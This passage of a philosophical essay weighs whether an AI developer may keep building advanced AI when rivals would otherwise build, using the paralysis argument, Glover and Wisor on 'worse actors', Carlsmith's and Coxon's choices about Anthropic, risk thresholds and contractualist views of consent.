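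A company whose AI is stolen made what the thief used, whereas a paused company only left rivals to use their own. This difference supports the bottom row of the table, except where rivals use methods that the paused company published.

The third row has the weakest support. A developer that reasons this way denies responsibility for harm that its own product made possible, yet accepts responsibility for harm that it only failed to prevent. This row also favors building the most, with a gap of seven points instead of three. A company could easily fall into this reasoning by describing misuse as the work of criminals and a rival's catastrophe as the result of the company's own absence.

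### The paralysis argument

Philosophers who accept a constraint against doing harm have another reason to want responsibility to stop at other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that without some limit, the constraint would forbid almost everything.

They start with a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The extra car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born. That child grows up, drives, delays other people and has children, and the effects multiply. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Over the generations, the trip for milk will therefore lead to many deaths and prevent many others. The driver has no idea which deaths these will be, and no reason to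 expect the trip to lead to more deaths than it prevents, or fewer.

Defenders of the constraint can't let these effects cancel out, because they hold that the reason not to do harm is stronger than the reason to do an equal amount of good. MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to the supermarket with rolling a pair of enchanted dice for a dollar, where a low total saves a life and a high one kills somebody. Anyone who accepts the constraint should refuse to roll, but nearly everything people do is much the same gamble. If they sit still at home, they seem merely to allow whatever happens. The constraint therefore seems to require doing as little as possible, which MacAskill and Mogensen regard as absurd and as a reason to doubt the usual view of harm.

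A rule that ends responsibility at other people's free choices would help only a little. It would clear the driver of murders committed by people who exist because of the trip. But most of the deaths in the story are accidents that nobody chose, caused by drivers whose attention lapsed. A broader rule, under which any voluntary act breaks the chain, would cover the accidents, since those drivers chose to drive. But it would also excuse the arms trader and the person who lent a car to a drunk friend.

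*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an online reply, points out that people blame arms traders without blaming every supplier whose goods made a murder possible, so they must be using a narrower idea of causing harm than "it would not have happened otherwise". That seems right, but someone still has to define that idea. Unruh tries limiting the constraint to direct or foreseeable harms and concludes that this fails too. The driver can foresee that somebody will die, though not who.

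Unruh's own answer is based on the risk to each person before anyone acts. If you put a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, you endanger the drivers below. If a rock is already there and you swap it for an identical one, your rock may be the one that kills somebody, but the swap doesn't increase anyone's risk. Driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks, because for any future person it is as likely to prevent a given harm as to cause it. The reason against doing harm is then too weak to require anyone to stay at home.

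The paralysis argument doesn't favor pausing, since a company that stops training new models still employs people, sells products and adds to the traffic. It doesn't rule out building either. MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to avoid paralysis by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future, which would permit acts aimed at reducing the risk of human extinction. Amodei and Lifland could each say that their own plan aims to reduce that risk.

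Unruh's answer is harder to apply to the developer than to the driver. She holds that lowering one risk doesn't make up for raising a different one. A company whose product makes one cancer more likely and another less likely is still doing harm, even if the two effects balance. If death from the developer's system and death from a rival's are the same harm, building is better than swapping rocks, because it lowers everyone's risk from 18% to 15%. If they are different harms, building exposes everyone to a 10% risk they would not face if the developer paused.

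## Testing the argument that someone worse would build anyway

A developer that accepts responsibility for what its system does can still argue that the danger would exist even if it didn't build. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, cited commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons why AI companies keep building something they believe could cause human extinction (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). That fear needs further argument before it can serve as a moral defence.

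1. If we pause, a rival will build.
2. The results of the rival's building would be as bad as the results of ours, or worse.
3. Our building would keep the rival from building, or would make what it builds safer.
4. An act that is normally wrong becomes permissible if it prevents someone else from bringing about results as bad or worse.
5. So we may build.

The argument fails unless the developer's building restrains the rival, but people who use it usually say only that a rival will build and would be worse. A burglar can't excuse himself by saying that a more violent gang planned to rob the same house if the gang still comes the next night. In the standing example, the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 18% to 5% if the developer builds. If it stayed at 18%, building would raise the total risk to 28%. A developer unsure whether it restrains its rival would need to be about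 77% confident that it does for building to have the lower expected total risk.

The moral premise also needs defending. Consequentialists will readily accept it, but someone who believes in a constraint against causing catastrophe needs a reason to think that a rival's willingness to do wrong removes that constraint.

### George, Glover and replaceable workers

The usual test case comes from Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, has small children and no job, and his wife's work is straining the family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical weapons, but the research will continue without him. If he refuses, the post will go to a man without his scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

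Williams thought that utilitarianism tells George to accept the job. His objection about responsibility in Jim's case applies here too. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) summarizes another of his objections, that nobody can think as a utilitarian and keep their integrity, meaning their loyalty to the commitments that make them who they are.

Jonathan Glover took the other side in a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He began by admitting that the excuse would cover even the gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen, which, as he put it, somebody would always have been willing to run. Hardly anyone takes the excuse seriously in that case, but he still found it very hard to refute if consequences are what matter.

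Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the argument. The question has to describe the act fully, so George should ask what would happen if every chemist took a weapons job that an equally qualified chemist would otherwise take. Not much would change if they did. If the question leaves out what other people will do, it can lead to disastrous advice, such as telling one country in a nuclear stand-off to disarm alone.

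Glover thought side effects were a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who takes the weapons job makes such work look more respectable to colleagues, while one who refuses on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job but plans to work slowly must lie constantly, and may start lying in the rest of life too. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover called spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it drops and more people sell.

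But the side effects might favor taking the job for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. Glover thought the excuse succeeds in such cases. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover argued that we can admire people who live by that principle and still think it sometimes leads them to the wrong decision. He added that it may be better not to publicize the cases where the excuse works.

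MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied the same reasoning to careers. A charity doctor who saves ten lives a week makes a difference of only one if the next applicant would have saved nine. On this view, an engineer who joins an oil company to give away her salary harms nobody if her replacement would have added at least as much carbon dioxide to the air.

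In other jobs, the replacement would have harmed different people. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt poor families whom another trader would have left alone. MacAskill thinks it can still be better for her to take the job if she does less harm than her replacement, just as it can be better to divert a runaway train towards fewer people. If she would do as much harm or more, he thinks the good she does with her salary has to be far greater than the harm. It doesn't seem right to him to kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others.

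A developer that adds 10 percentage points of risk and removes 13 resembles the trader who does less harm than her replacement. But MacAskill refuses to defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. He doubts that a morally sensitive person could do such work, and thinks the moral reasons against it, apart from its consequences, are typically much stronger than those against the careers he defends. Building advanced AI is legal and has many benefits, like most of those careers, but this developer runs a 10% risk of killing nearly everyone, which no oil engineer or wheat trader does.

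His best historical example also fits the developer badly. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A developer that wants to restrain its rivals by staying ahead has to be more efficient than they are.

### The moral problem of worse actors

In 2014 the philosopher Scott Wisor examined the excuse systematically, calling it "the moral problem of worse actors". The problem arises under four conditions.

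- Someone of at least average morals is considering an act that would normally be wrong.
- A worse actor intends to do it if the first one doesn't, with much worse consequences.
- The first actor can easily and reliably foresee both the worse actor's intention and how much worse the consequences would be.
- Only one of them can do the act at any given time, so doing it keeps the other out.

In one of Wisor's examples, superiors order an officer to raid a village that he believes poses no grave threat. A handful of people will die if he leads the raid, but if he refuses, a reckless captain will lead it and hundreds will die. The oil company Talisman is a real example. It held a minority stake in a Sudanese venture whose revenues helped the government fight a civil war. Under heavy pressure from campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to an Indian company that cared less about human rights groups'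 opinions. The Canadian government, which had regularly pressed Sudan over abuses, also lost influence there.

Wisor challenges two kinds of absolutist who think these cases are easy. An absolute deontologist holds that a wrong act stays wrong whatever others will do. Wisor asks them to suppose that George's refusal leads to a chemical weapon that kills hundreds of millions of people. A theory that gives those deaths no weight is hard to believe. An absolute consequentialist holds that the act with the better results is always right. Wisor replies with a commander who can lead a massacre of 1,000 innocent people or leave it to his deputy, who would kill the same number and also break somebody's finger. It is absurd to say that the commander must lead the massacre to prevent a broken finger.

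Wisor's own position lies between these. As the gap between the two sets of consequences grows, the act becomes permissible and may eventually become obligatory, but it remains "morally objectionable". In self-defence, he thinks, the usual reason against violence disappears because the attacker has forfeited the right not to be hurt. The villagers have not forfeited that right, so the officer who leads the raid still acts against a serious moral reason. Wisor makes an exception for acts so terrible that morality can at most permit them and can never require a decent person to do them.

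Because the reason against the act still applies, whoever does it takes on further duties. The first, which Wisor calls expressive responsibility, is to say publicly that the act is bad and that a different situation would be better. Internal regulatory responsibility means doing the act in the least harmful way and holding colleagues to the same standard, while external regulatory responsibility means working for rules that would stop anyone from doing it. Compensatory responsibility means bearing a large share of the cost of compensating victims. For example, George might give part of his salary to groups that help survivors of war.

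A company that withdraws should also condemn what it is withdrawing from, and it may owe some lesser compensation to people who suffer under its replacement. Companies that were never involved owe nothing for having stayed away.

Wisor knew how easily people abuse the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Defenders of the British slave trade said that if Britain stopped, other nations would increase their share. The prime minister, William Pitt, disputed this forecast, saying that France was busy with a rebellion in its Caribbean colony and that other countries lacked the capital. He also asked how anyone would ever end the trade if each nation waited for all the others. This objection could hold even if the forecast were correct, because a nation that waits for the rest gives them a reason to wait too.

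### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

AI development does not literally meet the condition that only one actor can do the act. Nolan reports that OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August 2026, and that Anthropic was said to be working on new models. Neither company's training run prevented the other's. Wisor sets aside cases in which harms add up, such as several arms dealers selling into the same war, because one dealer's sale doesn't block the next. Several AI companies that might each lose control of a system are more like those dealers than like two captains who can't both lead the same raid.

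A developer could reply that the first company to build superintelligence might be able to stop everyone else from building a dangerous version, so being first would meet Wisor's condition. But a company that builds today is only competing to be first, and each competitor can cause a catastrophe before any of them succeeds.

The condition fits a researcher choosing a job better than it fits a company. A researcher who takes a laboratory's only vacancy keeps someone else out of it, as in George's case. This doesn't hold if the laboratory would have hired both applicants. The difference between two competent researchers is also usually far smaller than the difference between two captains, so it can support only a weaker permission to take the job.

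The other conditions have problems too. Every company can believe it is the responsible one, but if three companies each think the other two are worse, at least two of them are wrong, and all three may keep building for the same reason. The difference in consequences also has to be large, and 18% is only a fifth more than 15%. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the one between a handful of deaths and hundreds, though it is still far bigger than a difference of one broken finger. Wisor gives no figure for how large the difference must be.

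A developer also can't easily and reliably foresee what its rivals would do. Wisor thinks a worse actor still matters despite that uncertainty, but he would give it less weight as confidence falls and as the difference in consequences shrinks. On his view, if the United States thought it only 40% likely that a harsher sponsor would take its place in supporting an abusive government, it should still consider that possibility when the result could be decades of war. A possible catastrophe caused by a rival's AI would therefore count even at low confidence. But the developer's own 10% risk is of a catastrophe of the same size, so the high stakes strengthen the case for pausing as well as the case for building.

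Even if the excuse works, Wisor's middle position leaves a developer with expressive, regulatory and compensatory duties. It can meet the first by warning the public, as several people at Anthropic have done, and the second by lobbying for limits that bind everyone, including itself. It could also pay for smaller harms or fund protections before anything goes wrong, but it couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. This makes Wisor's position harder to accept, because a developer relying on it could never provide most of the compensation it requires.

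Wisor also judges whether an actor is sincere by how it behaves over time. An oil company may have integrity if it reluctantly stays in one or two badly governed countries, but it does not if it signs contracts with every abusive regime it can find, always arguing that a competitor would be worse. By that measure, a developer that takes every chance to expand would have trouble showing that it builds only because it must.

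### Joining and leaving Anthropic

Carlsmith relies on the replacement argument more openly than most. In his November 2025 essay about joining Anthropic, he held that the benefits of advanced AI, such as better medicine and economic growth, don't currently justify the risk of anyone developing superintelligence. He thought any viable justification for trying must appeal to the possibility that someone else will do it anyway. He also warned against a bad version of the argument, in which a person says that others will build it anyway but joins because they want to be part of the action.

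Carlsmith believed that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and he supported worldwide limits to keep anyone from building superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. He joined Anthropic to help decide what character and values its model, Claude, should have. He also thought that Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race at some point, even if its rivals did not.

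One objection to continuing comes from decision theory. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma and the developers reason alike, each should choose the policy it wants all of them to follow, which is to stop. In a note to the essay, Carlsmith answered that some developers, and some who might enter the field later, say things suggesting that they would build even if the others agreed to stop. Their decisions don't depend on the kind of reasoning that might lead Anthropic to stop, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as a choice for them.

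The note shows that a pause wouldn't stop everyone, but not that it would stop too few to matter. Suppose, as before, that 11 of the 18 points of rival risk under a pause come from American companies and 7 from Chinese ones. If the pause led the American companies to halve their share while the Chinese companies kept going, the total would be 12.5%, below the 15% for building.

Carlsmith also pointed out weaknesses in his own case. He had compared the AI field with and without Anthropic, and he noted that a fair comparison has to include what the company's staff would be doing instead, since they might be making a rival safer or speeding it up. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing even if it crippled the business.

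Jacob Coxon was just as worried, but on 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. According to Nolan, Coxon thinks staff at Anthropic understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

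Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) portrays the safety work at the two companies as real but inadequate to the pressure they are under, and reports his view that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

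On MacAskill's subtraction, Coxon's departure probably made little difference inside Anthropic, which could hire somebody else, perhaps someone less worried, to do pretraining. The case for leaving therefore depends mostly on Glover's side effects, which were large here. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed him, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after the resignation, though the timing doesn't show that the resignation prompted it.

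Few people who resign can expect such an audience. Researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings for years, but the race continued. Coxon's appeal to his colleagues could matter more than his own departure. Wisor observes that George might hope to talk the other candidates out of the weapons job if only five people could do it, but not if dozens could. People who can train the most advanced models are scarcer than ordinary programmers, so companies might struggle to replace them if many refused together.

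### When others have already broken the rule

Carlsmith and Coxon both think it would be better if nobody built superintelligence yet. They disagree about whether someone should hold off while others build it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked for a general test of the argument that someone worse would build it anyway.

He first considered acting as though everyone would follow the same rule. This explains why nobody should assassinate an elected leader, but it would also require Ukraine to disband its army. He then tried a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. That would let Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let a blogger exaggerate a charity's merits, since plenty of people already mislead their readers online. The best version he could find allows someone to break a norm only if it has failed in such a way that keeping it means cooperating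 while an enemy takes advantage. A country that disarms among armed enemies is in that position, but an honest blogger isn't, because other people's misinformation doesn't doom the blogger to lose.

Alexander concluded that people who support the most responsible AI company break no such rule. AI companies employ tens of thousands of people and have attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, so any norm against supporting them has collapsed. But he noticed that the same reasoning would justify becoming a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others. He thought a person could turn the job down only by acting as if everyone obeyed the rule while knowing that they don't, which brings back the problem of the disbanded army.

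The test permits taking the guard's job only if its sole condition is that the norm has collapsed. Alexander's best version also requires that keeping the norm means losing to an enemy who breaks it, and someone who turns down the guard's job doesn't lose in that way. But the same two conditions don't clearly permit the developer in the standing example to build. Pausing raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 18%, which is far from certain defeat. It is more like another of Alexander's cases, in which honesty loses him 10% of his new subscribers. He thought that this loss wouldn't justify misleading people, and he couldn't say how large a loss would.

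A defender of building could answer that the losses that matter fall on other people. The prisoners are worse off with a more brutal guard. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, three percentage points of risk amount to 240 million expected deaths, more than any war has caused. This is a serious reply, but it abandons the search for a test that doesn't depend on counting consequences, and it would also justify the gentler guard in taking the job.

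Participants in an online forum debate about whether Anthropic should stop racing ran into the same difficulty. One said that building a doomsday machine is wrong in the way that murder is wrong, and that neither becomes acceptable because other people are doing it. Another replied that the two differ in an important way, because if you don't murder someone, that person lives, but if you don't race to build advanced AI, somebody else may build it and everyone may die anyway. The first participant answered that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed.

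The example of Bob leaves out the claim that building restrains the rival. If your attempt on Bob's life would keep the other murderers away, it would improve his chances of surviving, and he might ask you to make it. The defender of building had this kind of case in mind when he compared a developer to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The critic replied that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and AI companies don't have humanity's.

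When pressed on what would be acceptable, the critic said that building might be only "morally murky" if a company loudly announced that it was making a potential doomsday machine, told the public to shut down its whole industry, and lobbied seriously for a shutdown. Another participant read this as something like asking for consent. The critic still felt that the defender of building had missed the important idea that people shouldn't trust their own calculations of consequences when deciding whether to break a moral rule. An employee's personal warning wouldn't meet the critic's standard. Carlsmith wrote that no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone, but he spoke only for himself. Anthropic itself would have to say this and campaign for a law that would stop it from building.

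## Applying a rule against doing harm when the harm is only probable

A rule against causing a catastrophe would clearly forbid a developer from running a system it knew would kill everyone, but no developer knows that about its own system. In the running example, the system has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, so anyone who accepts the rule still has to decide what it requires when harm is possible but not certain.

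### Three ways to extend the rule

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains that a rule against doing harm can't cover only harm that is certain, because almost nothing is certain and the rule would almost never apply. People who accept the rule might instead forbid any risk of catastrophe, forbid only risks above a fixed probability, or give the rule less weight as the probability falls.

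If any risk is too much, the developer in the example must pause, even if its chance of causing a catastrophe is only one in a billion. It could hardly do anything else either. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that even crossing a street has some minuscule chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. This version of the rule also tends to make all risks equally bad. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three medicines that would cure a fatal disease but might themselves kill the patient, with chances of 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously use the last, but someone who treats a death as infinitely bad must rate all three the same, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. By that reasoning, a developer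 would achieve nothing by cutting its risk from 10% to 0.1%.

A fixed limit avoids this, but somebody has to defend the number. The developer may build under a 20% limit but not under a 2% limit. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, thinks it looks odd to call an act perfectly fine if it has a 27% chance of breaking a promise but strictly forbidden if the chance is 28%. He tries to derive a limit from the modest principle that people should reject an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level.

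In his example, he has tickets to a big game but dimly remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are breaking a promise, painting when he had promised nothing, enjoying the game with a clear conscience, and keeping a promise. If there is a 50% chance that he promised, painting avoids the worst outcome and gives him a 50% chance of the best, while going to the game gives him a 50% chance of the worst and no chance of the best. Either choice gives him a 50% chance of doing at least as well as enjoying the game with a clear conscience, so he should paint. If the chance that he promised is only 49%, the game is slightly more likely to turn out at least that well (51% against 49%), and the principle no longer tells him to paint.

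The developer's 10% is far below this limit. But Tarsney offers 50% only as a minimum standard, which stricter principles may tighten. He agrees that a judge can't ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and a 50% limit on the risk of killing everyone would be even harder to accept.

Huemer prefers to make the rule's force proportional to the probability of harm. If the reason against an act that is certain to cause a catastrophe has weight *W*, the reason against an act with a 10% chance of causing one has weight *W*/10. In the example, building lowers the total risk by three percentage points, or 0.03 of a catastrophe. The developer should therefore pause if *W*/10 is greater than 0.03, that is, if the rule counts for more than 0.3 of a catastrophe in addition to the deaths themselves.

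These versions also differ over what happens if every chance in the example is a tenth as large.

| Version of the rule | Own system's risk is 10% | Own system's risk is 1%, and rivals' risks shrink to match |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid any risk | Pause | Pause |
| Forbid risk above 2% | Pause | May build if the benefits are large enough |
| Forbid risk above 50% | May build if the benefits are large enough | May build if the benefits are large enough |
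| Force shrinks with the probability | Pause if *W* is above 0.3 | Pause if *W* is above 0.3 |

AI companies and governments seldom state their limits as probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that thresholds for intolerable risk are mostly qualitative or tied to what a model can do, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making biological weapons. A company could stay within such a limit without anyone knowing whether its risk was 0.1% or 10%.

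### Two permitted releases that together break the limit

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the best-known objection to fixed limits. In their case, two skiers going down a mountain on different paths will each set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them. You believe that you may kill someone who is trying to murder others but must never kill someone who endangers them by accident, and you can't tell whether either skier is doing it deliberately. For each skier, the chance that he is innocent is just below your limit, so you may shoot either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the limit, so it seems you may not shoot both.

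The same thing happens with AI releases. Suppose a developer accepts a 2% limit on the chance of causing a catastrophe and has two systems ready, each with large benefits and an independent 1.5% chance of causing one. The limit permits the developer to release either system, whether or not it releases the other. But if it releases both, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (0.985 × 0.985), or about 3%, which is over the limit.

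Some acts are acceptable separately but wrong together. Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but that explodes if she cuts both. Two AI systems that are safe separately might likewise be dangerous in combination. But in the 1.5% case, neither release makes the other more dangerous, so it is hard to see why doing both should be wrong if each is right regardless of the other. A company could also evade a limit on single releases by shipping a 3% upgrade in two halves.

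The developer could answer by applying the 2% limit to its whole course of action, so that after one release with a 1.5% risk it would have only about 0.5% left. Huemer thinks this fails over a long series of acts. Courts that convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit would still almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials, so the limit would rule out nearly any system of criminal justice. Applying the limit this way would also make the standard depend on people's histories. Jurors who had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger proof next time than new jurors would. Likewise, a new AI company could use its full 2%, while an established one that had used up its share would have to stop, even if its next system was the safer of the two. Counting other companies' releases would remove the new company's advantage,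 but then one company's launch could make a later launch by another company wrong.

The courtroom objection is weaker when the harm is extinction. A society has to keep holding trials and can survive occasional wrongful convictions, but it doesn't have to keep building new AI models indefinitely, and it can't survive extinction. A limit on the total risk a developer may impose over its lifetime would be demanding but not absurd.

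Tarsney instead judges each choice separately, with no further limit on the pair. He applies this even to a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet, since the marksman still decides about each skier. But if the only possible shot hits both skiers or neither, the marksman makes a single choice, which breaks the limit. Tarsney therefore has to say that you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them one at a time, which he admits is extremely counterintuitive. By the same reasoning, a developer may launch, on the same morning, two systems that each carry a 1.5% risk, but not one indivisible system with the same 3% total risk. It may also make a hundred launches at 1.5% each, for a combined risk of 78%.

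Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend fixed limits on risk by basing them on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the risk that you kill him wrongly, but not to the risk to the other skier. So if each risk is below the limit, you may shoot both skiers.

This reply doesn't help an AI developer, because its releases all endanger the same people, each of whom faces the full 3%. Huemer also shows that limits on the risk to each person can give terrible results. In his example, a soldier can end a just war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, with a million innocent people inside. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city.

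If the rule's force shrinks as the harm becomes less probable, the problem of the two releases disappears. Both together count against the developer about twice as much as one, and there is no threshold that they cross together but not separately. The drawback is that enough good can now outweigh any reason against causing a catastrophe, and Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. AI developers expect enormous benefits, so they could immediately use this reasoning to justify taking the risk.

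Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, thinks some discounting of harms for risk is unavoidable. Nobody treats the tiny chance of killing a pedestrian on a drive to buy popcorn and chocolate as a certain killing. But if enough people make such trips, a pedestrian will die so that others can have snacks. Lazar believes deontologists can discount for risk without abandoning their view, though these long-run deaths make it difficult. Martin Smith suggests ignoring some risks entirely, based on how abnormal the harm would be rather than how improbable. A developer might then ignore the risk of a freak coincidence but not that of an equally improbable failure of a kind its own tests had shown.

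### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström begins by imagining a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead is opening for a ship, and the impatient driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was still unreleased when he wrote.

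Häggström points out three differences between the driver's case and Altman's, and thinks all three give Altman even more reason for restraint. Nobody has a reliable probability that the AI system will cause a catastrophe, eight billion people are at risk instead of four people (though the benefits are larger too), and the driver at least asks his passengers.

The taxi comparison leaves out rivals. A passenger who refuses the jump waits five minutes in safety, but a developer that pauses in the running example leaves everyone with an 18% risk. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes is coming up behind the taxi and has an 18% chance of killing everyone in it, while jumping leaves a total risk of 15%. A sane passenger might then agree to the jump. Häggström discusses the idea that someone else will build the AI if we don't, but he uses it to explain how companies behave and warns that explaining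 their behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it.

He then asks how small a risk would be acceptable. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 8,000, which seems far too many for a single product. But he hesitates to rely on this calculation, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses leads to well-known problems. Pascal's Wager, for instance, recommends belief in God because of a small chance of an infinite reward. This worry hardly applies to the running example, since 10% isn't a tiny probability.

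According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that people name the highest extinction risk they would accept from continued AI development, which he called their "Faust parameter". Aaronson put his own at 2%, arguing that the hope of AI averting other threats to humanity's existence justifies a risk of that size. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage.

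Aaronson's 2% limit applies to AI development as a whole. If it applied only to the developer's own system, it would forbid the developer to build. Both totals in the example exceed the limit, and so does the 4% risk from secret projects that remained under the coordinated pause considered earlier. A Faust parameter can therefore show that humanity's position is unacceptable without showing a single developer which option to take.

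Häggström also warns against applying the 2% figure to each release. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for every new version of Claude and Gemini. Humanity's chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below half at the 35th release, to 49.3%. To keep the total risk from 35 releases within 2%, developers would have to hold the average risk of each to about 0.06%.

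*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a stricter view and concludes that people must refuse the risk now, because promising to stop later only postpones the decision. It argues that someone who accepts a risk of extinction once will find reasons to accept it again until extinction happens, much as someone who keeps playing Russian roulette for a million dollars a round will eventually die. This assumes that the risks don't shrink. If the first system carried a 2% risk, the next 1%, the one after that 0.5% and so on, the total would never reach 4%. A commenter adds that a successful system might make the world safe enough to end the series. The post allows an exception if AI lowers the overall risk of extinction. In the standing example, building does lower it, as long as the 15% and 18% cover the whole period of danger and not just one release.

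### Asking for consent

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why it is hard to require AI developers to get the same consent from everyone they endanger. If every person had a veto, a single refusal would stop any project that affects many people, and technological progress would end. Without vetoes, some people would bear the risk without agreeing to it, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to speak of informed consent when they can't opt out.

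A veto over one developer's plans would also do little about the risk from its rivals. If that developer pauses, an 18% risk remains, though nobody agreed to it. If everyone could veto every developer, a single objector could stop the whole industry. Some people would welcome that, but the same power would let one objector stop other projects, such as a new railway.

Häggström would ask for collective consent through democracy. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. He also cites polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence, so a developer can't assume that voters would consent.

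Democratic approval could partly substitute for individual consent. It would answer the complaint that a private company had decided for everyone. Legislatures already do something like this when they set safety standards for dams and aircraft, and few people think each resident below a dam should have a veto. But a vote wouldn't mean that the losing side had agreed to the risk, and people in Brazil or India, who would also die in a catastrophe, can't vote in an American election. Someone who thinks each person has an absolute right against such a risk will say that no majority can give that right away. If the rule against doing harm can be outweighed, fair approval might reduce its weight, and an international agreement would reduce it more than a national vote.

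### A lower risk for everyone

A developer might say it needs no vote because building is in each person's interest. Everyone faces an 18% risk if it pauses and a 15% risk if it builds. Nobody has to lose for others to gain, so each person could reasonably accept its decision.

This argument resembles ex ante contractualism. Contractualists think an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, but they disagree about how to treat risk. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a policy by what each person could expect from it beforehand (ex ante), while his opponents judge it by who ends up suffering (ex post). Suppose a vaccine lowers everyone's chance of dying in an epidemic from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, but kills a few people who would never have caught the disease. Everyone has reason to want the vaccine beforehand,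 but an ex post judgment looks at the people it killed.

Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Frick's approach has implications that contractualists and many other nonconsequentialists would find very hard to accept, and that contractualists should judge risks ex post (afterwards) rather than ex ante (beforehand). *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view can't explain why society owes compensation to people harmed by a useful but risky practice, since they had good reason to accept the risk. Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the ex ante view gives moral importance to irrelevant facts about who the victims are, while the ex post view gives implausible answers about socially useful risks. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

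The dispute matters less for the developer than for a vaccine, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no group that gained at the victims' expense. Someone killed by the developer's system could complain that a pause would have given them an 82% chance of living, if the two companies' risks are unrelated. If the developer pauses and a rival's system kills them instead, they could complain that the developer gave up a chance to protect them. Both complaints are about the loss of a life, so an ex post comparison can't rank one above the other without a view on whether killing people is worse than failing to save them.

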